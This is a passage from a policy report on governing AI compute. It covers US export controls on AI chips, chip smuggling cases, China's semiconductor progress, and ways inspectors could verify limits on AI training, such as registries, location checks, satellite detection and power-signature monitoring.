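after t years. Estimates of r range from the 3 that Scher and colleagues assumed in 2025 to the 10 or more that IFP thought possible in August 2026.

Suppose governments ban training runs above 10^25 FLOP because they think a model trained with that much compute could help someone build a biological weapon. About 10,000 H100s can do a run of that size in two weeks. The table shows how much compute it would take to train an equally capable model in later years, and how many H100s could supply that compute in two weeks.

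| Years after the ban | Compute needed, r = 3 | H100s needed | Compute needed, r = 10 | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 | 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 |
| 1 | 3.3×10^24 | 3,300 | 10^24 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1.1×10^24 | 1,100 | 10^23 | 100 |
| 3 | 3.7×10^23 | 370 | 10^22 | 10 |

After three years, the limit would be 27 to 1,000 times too high to serve its purpose. At the faster rate, the developer would need fewer chips than the 16 H100s that MIRI's draft would let anyone keep without declaring them. Governments could lower the limit every year, but a rule written for a few very large companies would then apply to universities and small firms.

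The leading companies use better training methods too, so these methods do not remove their advantage. Chokepoints are therefore likely to remain useful longer in a race than for enforcing a fixed limit.

Falling requirements could eventually weaken controls on factories as well. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex, and they expect this to remain true for some years. If simpler chips became good enough for a dangerous training run, a smaller and less advanced factory would be enough. They expect hidden data centres to become a problem before hidden factories do.

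### When each chokepoint might weaken

These dates are for China. A country without its own chip industry will depend on foreign suppliers for longer, unless China starts exporting AI chips in large numbers. "Weaken" means that China could replace a substantial part of what foreign suppliers withhold, even if its own product is worse.

| Chokepoint | Early date | Late date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
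| Sales of finished AI chips | 2026, with a Chinese share of 80–90% | 2028, with a share of nearly 90% | TrendForce for the early date; the bank UBS, in Hindustan Times, for the late one |
| Advanced packaging | 2026, when Huawei stacks logic in phone chips | 2030, when it plans to do so in AI chips | Huawei's roadmap, as described by Epoch AI |
| HBM | 2028, when Nvidia's advantage in supply falls to 11 times | After 2030 | Epoch AI |
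| Chip design | 2030, with the first stacked Ascend chip | After 2030 | Huawei's roadmap; Epoch AI |
| Advanced fabrication | 2031, Huawei's target for matching the density of a 1.4-nanometre process | Later, if yields stay low | Huawei's roadmap; Epoch AI |
| EUV lithography | 2028–2030, for the first working chips | 2043, if China takes as long as ASML did | Reuters, in TrendForce; calculated from IO+ |
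| Fixed limit of 10^25 FLOP | Within a year, if r is 10 | Two to three years, if r is 3 | IFP; Scher and colleagues |

In the last row, a limit counts as weak once reaching the same ability takes a tenth as much compute. The date of 2043 assumes that China, which completed its prototype in 2025, will take 18 years from that point, as ASML did. The actual date will probably be earlier, because China can copy a machine that already exists.

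Forecasts have both overestimated and underestimated China's progress in chips. Chinese media reported in March 2025 that Huawei would begin trial production with an EUV machine that year, which nobody has confirmed, while TrendForce nearly doubled its forecast for the Chinese share of the market within eight months. The order of events is easier to predict than their dates. South Korea is likely to lose its hold over China's memory supply before the Netherlands loses its hold over lithography, so an offer of memory in return for safety commitments will be worth most in the next two years or so.

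## How well the export controls work in practice

American export controls on AI chips are the closest existing test of plans to enforce safety rules by withholding chips. Since October 2022, Washington has tried to keep the best chips from China, a rich country that badly wants them. A coalition of supplier states would face the same problem with any large country that stayed outside it. But the plans also involve offering chips to countries that adopt safety rules, and Washington has never made China such an offer. The controls therefore provide evidence of how well chips can be withheld, but not of what an offer would achieve.

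### Four years of changing rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs the controls, has often had to respond to how companies adapted to its previous rule. The first controls covered advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and Americans who help Chinese chip factories, according to Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China*. These controls restricted a chip only if it both computed fast and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia therefore designed two versions of its chips for China, the A800 and H800, that exchanged data more slowly.

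A year later, BIS dropped the data-exchange test. It also set a limit on performance density, which is a chip's computing power relative to its area, so that buyers could not reach the same total computing power with more, smaller chips. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) lists about 45 destinations for which exporters now needed a licence, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. They also needed one to sell to a company with a Chinese parent anywhere in the world.

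The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have gone much further. It required licences worldwide, favoured 18 close partners, capped chip exports to many other countries, and controlled model weights for the first time, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Just before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

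| Date | Measure | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls | Licences for advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment going to China |
| October 2023 | First extension | New performance limits, more countries, and Chinese-owned companies everywhere |
| December 2024 | Second extension | Limits on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Worldwide licences, with compliance due in May |
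| January 2025 | Foundry rule | More checks by chipmakers and packagers on the chips they handle |
| April 2025 | H20 ban | Nvidia needs a licence to sell the H20, a chip it designed for China |
| May 2025 | Diffusion rule dropped | BIS stops enforcement, but leaves the older controls in place |
| July 2025 | H20 reversal | Washington says it will license the H20 after all |
| September 2025 | Affiliates Rule | Entity List limits extended to affiliates of listed companies; suspended in November |
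| January 2026 | H200 licences | Washington opens the way for sales to China, with a 25% tariff |
| November 2026 | Remote access rule | Licences for data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies; formal repeal of the diffusion rule |

The suspension of the Affiliates Rule was due to end on 9 November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolongs it to 10 January 2027.

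### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

After October 2023, a Chinese company could not lawfully buy advanced chips through a foreign subsidiary, but it could apparently still rent time on someone else's. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* (January 2025), the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data centre capacity within a few years. Meta had roughly that much worldwide at the start of 2024. Patel thought much of the Malaysian capacity was for ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and other Chinese customers.

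The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to close this gap with a rule that it filed on 16 November 2026 and that took effect three days later. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre, in any country, that supplies a significant amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Data centres that already serve these companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or face future export restrictions, so the effect of the rule will not be clear for some months.

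The bureau exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers. Systems that generate new content do not qualify, and data centres that American companies run abroad get no exemption, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips are for, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. BIS exempts chips for companies with an American headquarters or parent, provided suppliers file reports. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies.

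The limit on rented computing power is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. For an H100 working with 8-bit numbers, that is about 2,000 × 8 = 16,000. The limit therefore equals

12,000,000 / 16,000 = 750 H100s,

the same figure that TechCrunch reached, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). WilmerHale calls this notably low. At 40% of their peak speed, 750 H100s would need more than six months to do 10^25 FLOP, but only 19 days to do 10^24, the lowest of the proposed treaty limits. BIS also adds up chips by data centre, or across data centres that work as one. A cap on training would have to add them up by developer.

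BIS will decide on applications for these data centres case by case. It could in principle grant licences only to customers that test their models for dangerous capabilities, which would turn the export control into the kind of bargain that O'Keefe and Belfield propose. BIS justifies the rule by citing foreign states' military and intelligence uses of AI, including for cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.

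The rule also affects America's partners. BIS announced it on 15 November, the day Singapore and Israel signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States. Singapore is one of the five countries that now need licences. Holland & Knight warns that Israeli designers of advanced chips cannot qualify for the easier "authorized" status, so foundries will need a licence to ship these designers' chips unless BIS has already approved the designer. Any coalition that withholds chips will have to decide whether to apply controls this strict to its own members.

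### Legal doubts and pending bills

BIS may have claimed more power than Congress has given it. It used to advise companies that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to access through the cloud, which suggests it thought it needed a new law. WilmerHale reports that the bill had some bipartisan support but had not become law by 18 November.

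The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now maintains that its 2023 rule already covered rented chips. National Law Review ridicules this as a ban that nobody had noticed, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's claims about earlier deals contestable. The bureau's own *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the new rule, and WilmerHale takes this as a sign that departments disagreed. If a court found that BIS had exceeded its powers, the remote access bill would be the obvious remedy.

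A second bill, the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require controlled AI chips to have a way of confirming their location. No such requirement was in force in August 2026, when IFP was still recommending one. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the November rule as "an important step" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). However, the rule is easier to repeal than a law would be.

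### What is proved about leakage

The strongest evidence of smuggling comes from a criminal case in New York. In October 2026, Ting-Wei Sun, a former contractor for the American server maker Super Micro, pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to smuggle goods, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

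The plea establishes that there was a conspiracy, but not its size. Prosecutors say that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. The larger figure is for purchases (The Vanguard USA, *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*). Super Micro's co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges against him (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). A third defendant is a fugitive, and Super Micro is not a defendant.

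The case against Moonshot AI is much weaker so far. On 22 July 2026, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to The Straits Times' *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*. No court has tested his accusation. Acquiring the servers without a licence would have broken the controls, but renting servers in Thailand was arguably legal at the time.

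Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. Some experts doubted that Fable could have been the main source of K3's abilities, because the two models were released so close together (Hamit, 2026, *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*). Moonshot had not replied when the article was published, and China had rejected similar accusations before.

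In November, Bloomberg reported that Moonshot had signed contracts in August to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, citing documents filed with regulators in Beijing, according to The Standard's *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts*. Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). Days earlier, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) described reports that the company was looking for chips to rent in Europe.

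Congress has been examining Nvidia. The US government reportedly investigated Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, for smuggling chips to China. Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, resigned in November after reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, and returned less than two weeks later. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang said he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He also said Nvidia had complied with the controls. Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that the Justice Department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company, though lawmakers intend to keep investigating.

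| Claim | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A contractor conspired to send Nvidia servers to China | Proved by his guilty plea |
| At least $510 million worth of servers reached China within weeks | Alleged in the indictment |
| Super Micro's co-founder took part | Alleged; he denies it |
| Moonshot used GB300 chips in Thailand | Alleged by the White House |
| Moonshot rented B300 servers in China | Reported from filings that Moonshot disputes |
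| Nvidia broke the controls | Not proved; Nvidia denies it |

Court cases cover only the schemes that investigators find, so they can't be used to measure total smuggling. IFP's estimate that smuggled and rented chips together make up more than two-fifths of China's supply is therefore useful but hard to check. Judging by the Moonshot contracts, a server with Nvidia's newest chips costs about $450,000 in the United States. If each server holds eight chips, $2.5 billion would buy around 44,000 chips, or roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 2% of the 4.6 million H100-equivalents that IFP expects China to have in 2026. Even if every server in the case had reached China, they would account for only a small part of IFP's estimate of smuggled and rented chips. The rest would have to be rented chips, unprosecuted smuggling, or error in the estimate.

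### Signs that the shortage is real

Chinese companies appear to pay far more for the best chips than American companies do. The contracts attributed to Moonshot value each server at 13.5 million yuan, or about $2 million, which The Standard puts at roughly 350% above the American price. At that price, a company can buy about 22% as many chips as it could with the same budget at the American price. This evidence comes from a single set of disputed documents, and the value in a filing may differ from what anyone paid.

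The Standard also reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 graphics cards in October, at a list price of over $35 billion, or about $12,000 per card. Companies that could freely buy Nvidia's best AI chips would probably not spend so much on graphics cards. If the report is right, the order suggests that Chinese companies have the money to buy more computing power but cannot get the kind they want.

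Leading Chinese developers say much the same. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In January 2026, Justin Lin, then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that American computing power might be 10 to 100 times greater than China's. IFP's estimate of a tenfold American advantage is at the lower end of that range. Lin said that serving customers used up most of Qwen's chips, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts of computing power to research. He gave Chinese companies at most a 20% chance of overtaking the leading American developers within three to five years.

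The shortage has also pushed Chinese developers to economise. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it activates only some of its parameters, or weights, for each piece of text. It has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time. A common rule of thumb for the compute needed to train a model is

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters in use × pieces of text.

DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion pieces of text, which took about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. Using every parameter for each piece would have taken about 18 times as much computation. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster than longer ones. American developers use these methods too, so the chip shortage is not the only reason for them, but it makes them more valuable in China.

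### How much the controls slow Chinese AI

Nobody knows how many chips Chinese developers would have without the controls, so every estimate of the net effect depends on a guess. IFP links the tenfold American advantage to a lead of about eight months. The controls did not cause all of that lead, because American companies would probably have spent more on chips without them. IFP's figures imply a growth rate that gives the following results.

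| American advantage without controls | Lead without controls | Part of the eight months due to controls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 months | 8 months |
| Threefold | 3.8 months | 4.2 months |
| Fivefold | 5.6 months | 2.4 months |

These estimates leave out the compounding effect that Anthropic expects from a lead in chips. They also leave out the possibility that a shortage of chips may lead Chinese developers to more efficient training methods. But DeepSeek publishes many of its methods, and American companies can then use them on far more chips. Such methods would therefore do little to narrow the American lead, but they would reduce the compute that anyone needs to build a dangerous model.

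Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to judge the controls by results. Yu (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*, reports that the model came close to leading American systems although Moonshot had comparatively little computing power. If Moonshot trained it on a small number of legally obtained chips, the controls matter less than their supporters think. If the White House is right about the GB300 servers, K3 is evidence of leakage, but it is little evidence of what the controls could do if companies obeyed them. If K3 owes its strength to distillation, stricter chip controls might not have changed much. Semafor's technology editor argues in *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* that governments can't stop software at the border, and that American developers should strengthen their own defences instead.

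The US export controls are only partly responsible for China's shortage of AI chips, because Beijing's reluctance to buy the H200 adds to it. The controls have probably greatly reduced the computing power available to Chinese developers and delayed them by some months. There is no good evidence that they have held China back by years.

### What enforcing an agreement would take

A licence rule depends on people who can check where chips go, and a site visit alone may not be enough. According to the indictment in the Super Micro case, Sun made false statements to a Commerce Department officer who had come to inspect servers that were already in China. An inspector also needs a list of the exact chips that should be at a site and a reliable way to identify each one.

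With such a list, a small staff could do a lot. If 2% of the chips at a site are missing, the chance that a random check of 150 finds at least one gap is

1 − 0.98^150 ≈ 95%.

A larger data centre does not require a much larger sample, but customs officers and inspectors would still have to be in the relevant countries and have the right to enter.

Enforcing the controls requires the help of states through which chips pass, and some of them profit from the trade. BIS says it may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, stricter licensing or a lower status in the export control system. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. A safety agreement would probably need to offer such countries something as well. Indonesia, for example, now faces American licence requirements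 and is a founding signatory of China's AI organisation, so it could turn to Beijing if the terms were too harsh.

Enforcers also have to know who ultimately owns and uses each chip. The November rule applies to a data centre's customers, to their parent companies, and to customers that train or supply models for Chinese companies, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If a data centre refuses to provide this information, BIS presumes the exporter knows of a forbidden use. A safety agreement could adopt the same presumption, so inspectors would not have to prove what happened inside an uncooperative data centre. The monthly reports on chips sent to American companies in the five countries could also become part of Belfield's proposed registry.

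China objects to the current US export controls and has no duty to help enforce them. If it joined an agreement, its own officials would have to look for undeclared chips, and fewer chips would probably escape oversight. The record of the US controls is therefore a better guide to how an agreement would work against a large country that stayed outside it than to how one would work with China as a member.

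Leakage also undermines a fixed limit on training more than it undermines a lead in computing power. The $510 million worth of servers in the Super Micro indictment would contain about 9,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, equivalent to roughly 20,000 H100s. That is less than half a percent of China's expected computing power in 2026, so it would barely change the race with the United States. But if those chips were in one place and ran at 40% of peak speed, they could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about a week.

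## Whether chips can show that an agreement is being kept

Smuggled chips would undermine a limit on AI training only if inspectors failed to find them or to notice how they were being used. Inspectors would have to track new chips, find existing ones, and check how known chips are used. In the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed, most measures concern known chips. Finding hidden chips gets less attention, although a country could use undeclared data centres to evade the limit.

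Inspectors could already count the chips in a data centre if the government there agreed. But nobody has yet built a device that can prove to a rival government what a chip has computed without revealing a company's secrets.

### Tracking new chips

Inspectors would start at the few fabs and packaging plants that make advanced AI chips. At the fab, they would record how many working processors came off the wafers. At the packaging plant, they would compare that number with the number of memory stacks received and finished chips shipped. If each chip needs eight stacks and the plant received eight million, it can't have made more than a million chips. If it reports making 900,000, it should have 800,000 stacks left over.

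Each finished chip would then go into a registry like the one Belfield proposes, and inspectors would visit data centres to compare the chips in the racks with the registry. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think such visits could begin immediately. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure nobody removed any.

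The registry is still a proposal, and even a small error in it would matter. One percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips is about 200,000. If each was as fast as an H100, they could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about five months. But they would need roughly 200 megawatts of power, so a single site that held them all would be hard to miss. Inspectors who both count chips and look for large buildings are less likely to miss a violation than those who do only one.

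Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a check based on signal delay that can also help confirm a chip's location. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message and measures how long the chip takes to reply with proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Servers in several places can narrow this down, though cables and equipment add delays that make the result less exact. Engineers have demonstrated the method on H100s. Scher and Thiergart warn that it fails if someone extracts the secret key that a chip uses to identify itself.

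Companies have begun to use location checks, but only on a small scale. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that confirms which chips they have and where, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, or about half a percent of the world total. Nvidia also plans to visit customers after delivery to check that the chips are still there.

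The Chip Security Act would legally require location checks in the United States. It would also require chipmakers to tell the government if they suspected that any of their advanced AI processors had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last congressional leader whose approval the act needed agreed on 3 December to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress still has to pass that bill.

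The chip industry has given mixed accounts of whether this is feasible. In March, its American trade association called the requirements untested and possibly unworkable. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports his account, citing MIT Technology Review. Nvidia has not confirmed it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, concluded in September that signal checks would also be the cheapest way to comply.

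The act would let the government find a diverted chip but not switch it off. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require advanced chips to confirm they had a valid licence before they could go online. Both laws would cover only chips that the United States can regulate. Chinese-made chips would need a similar system that Beijing accepted.

### Finding the chips that already exist

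Owners would bring most existing chips under an agreement by declaring them. Inspectors would need an independent estimate to compare with the declarations. The best public estimate comes from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could identify the owners of many of the other 4.5 million, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. The largest hidden cluster could then contain roughly a million chips at most.

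Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates ownership from chipmakers' revenue, company statements, analysts' research and press reports of large purchases. The estimates do not show who uses the chips, so chips that OpenAI and Anthropic rent are counted under the cloud companies that own them. The estimates of Chinese computing power also leave out smuggled chips. The 4.5 million untraced chips may therefore include many ordinary chips with small owners, and the total may leave out some hidden chips.

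Such a count would need constant updating. In January 2026, Epoch AI put the world's stock at just over 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. That is about a quarter less than the total Koopmanschap and Barten used in July, if both figures count the same thing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) explains that the ownership data also combine Chinese customers into a single group. The data therefore could not be used to settle a dispute about a particular Chinese company.

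Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and usually has rows of cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on a building of that size. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of equipment as a hospital or a supermarket. At 100, nothing visible from outside sets the site apart. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody has tried to hide them. They think nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000.

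The 10,000 figure comes from one small study. In 2025, Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built a program that identified data centres. It found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed four sites, all below 4 megawatts. Four missed sites are too few to show where detection stops working. A larger effort might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may already be able to. But newer chips do more work per watt, so a 10-megawatt site will hold more computing power each year.

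Electricity records could narrow the search if utilities shared them, although factories and cryptocurrency mines use power in a similar way to data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The estimate probably missed some company-owned and Chinese sites. If one team of inspectors can visit 100 sites a year, 14 teams could visit all the large ones annually, but the smaller ones might require 300 teams.

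People may reveal what satellites miss. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, recommend whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and intelligence work, which governments could start with little preparation. How well these work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Suppose a secret project needs 200 people, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is

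1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%.

If fear of punishment cuts each person's chance of blowing the whistle to 0.1%, the chance that anyone does falls to 18%. Whistleblowing would therefore work much better in some countries than in others, and each government would probably rely on its own spies as well. IFP expects intelligence agencies to play a large part in any agreement that governments reach before better technology is ready.

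### What a limit requires inspectors to find

How small a site inspectors must be able to find depends on where governments set the limit. An H100 does about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, half the 8-bit speed in the earlier examples. At 40% of that speed, N chips reach a limit of L FLOP after

L / (N × 4×10^14) seconds.

| H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
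|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |

To enforce a ban on runs above 10^27 FLOP, inspectors would mainly have to find very large sites. A site of 10,000 chips, about the smallest that satellites reliably detect, would need eight years to reach that limit. A ban at 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP is much harder to enforce from outside, because a site of 1,000 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in a month and satellites could miss it. Governments would need a registry and inspections to know where the chips were before anyone assembled them.

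The table also shows why MIRI's draft treaty can ban runs above 10^24 FLOP and still leave clusters of up to 16 H100s undeclared, since 16 chips would take about five years to reach that threshold. The exemption works less well for the draft's lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP, which an undeclared cluster of 16 could cross in less than three weeks.

Better training methods will make the inspectors' job harder. Once a model with a given ability takes 10^25 FLOP to train, down from 10^27 today, a site with 10,000 chips could train it in about a month instead of eight years. Developers can also spread a training run across several data centres, so Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to looking for buildings.

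### Checking what known chips are doing

As a fallback, inspectors with full access to a site can always cut its power and check that it stays off, which requires no new technology. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this reliable, but it also stops hospitals, businesses and scientists from using the chips. Researchers are therefore looking for ways to let permitted work continue.

One method is to have operators record every job their chips run, so that inspectors can check whether the unexplained time would be enough for a forbidden training run. In 30 days, 10,000 H100s can do about 10^25 FLOP. If the limit is 10^24 FLOP, the operator has to account for more than 90% of the chips' time, and with 100,000 chips the share rises to 99%. Inspectors would also have to add up the gaps from month to month, because a long training run could be spread across many of them.

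To test the records, inspectors could repeat a randomly chosen part of a declared training run in a separate data centre and compare the result with the operator's saved copy of the model. Both countries would have to trust that data centre not to leak the code or the data. Scher and Thiergart say this would be difficult, and nobody has built such a data centre. Repeating a calculation exactly is also hard, because AI systems can produce slightly different results each time.

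Limiting the connections between chips would require less access to secrets. Chips training a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, while a chip answering users' questions sends out only a little text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups, so that the groups could serve users but could not train a model together efficiently. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. A group of 128 H100s working alone would take more than six years to reach 10^25 FLOP but only about seven and a half months to reach 10^24, so this method would work much better for a limit of 10^25 than for one of 10^24.

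Another option is to monitor the cables that leave the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a gateway that makes a short digital fingerprint, called a hash, of everything that passes through. The operator keeps the data and gives inspectors only the fingerprints. Inspectors can later pick some fingerprints at random and ask the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it against the declared work. If the operator has misreported one record in a thousand, a check of 3,200 records has a 96% chance of finding at least one misreported record, however large the data centre is.

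The gateway would make it hard to get the results of secret work out of a data centre, but it would not directly stop the work inside. It would need guards or inspectors to make sure the data centre has no other connections. Cankaya and colleagues have specified the device but not built it. They estimate that a demonstration model would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, which is very little compared with the price of a data centre.

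### What power measurements have shown

Power use can reveal what a chip is doing without giving inspectors access to its data. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. When they tried to disguise training, the software detected most attempts, although one disguise often succeeded until they added another test. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

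That software learned from examples of training, so it may miss training that is disguised in a new way. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded only permitted work on an H200 and built a monitor that flagged anything different. The monitor found all 188 episodes of training that he had hidden among permitted work, half of them within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

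This result is promising, but the test was small. Kimpson used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the largest models. If 10,000 chips had such monitors and each raised false alarms at the same rate, inspectors would get more than 1,100 an hour. They would have to combine readings from many chips or ignore brief alarms. The method also depends on an honest recording of permitted work at the start. If the operator corrupts that recording, the monitor can miss training.

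A single meter for the whole building would be easier to install. Large training runs alternate about once a second between heavy calculation and exchanging results, so their power use rises and falls at the same rate. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated using a meter to detect this pattern. With five minutes of data, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. With a full day of data, it detected at least 87% of runs that used the best disguise they found. In small training tests, that disguise required roughly two to four times as much compute.

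An operator who has to use that much extra compute has less reason to cheat, even if the meter sometimes fails. But Kimpson and colleagues have not tested the method in a real data centre. Other work with a similar rhythm could also set off the meter, so an alarm would justify an inspection but would not prove a violation.

### Building the checks into chips

The most ambitious plans would have chips report on their own use. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a secure case with a smaller "guarantee processor". Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip would pass through this second processor, which would keep track of the chip's work. It could then sign a statement, for instance that a model took less than a certain amount of compute to train, without revealing the model or the exact amount. If someone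 tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys and could also permanently disable the AI chip.

The guarantee processor could enforce rules as well as check them. It might stop a training run that exceeds a limit, or require several governments to approve the run first. Petrie and colleagues suggest that it could also block the chip unless the owner installed an update every few months, which would let governments change the rules. A group of states with this power could stop work in data centres around the world, and Baker and colleagues want several parties to approve any such action.

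Some of the parts already exist. Nvidia's chips can encrypt the data they process and prove which software they are running, and H100s have counters that record how many operations they do. However, engineers built those counters to find faults, not to resist tampering by the chips' owners. Petrie and colleagues admit that their full design is technically difficult and that early versions may have to be less secure.

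*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring and controlling AI hardware. Cloud companies could already share their billing records, and power meters can already reveal large computing sites. The methods a treaty would need most, such as secure counters in chips and mathematical proof of what a training run did, are the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to build them into chips, and that the chips would then take four more years to spread widely enough.

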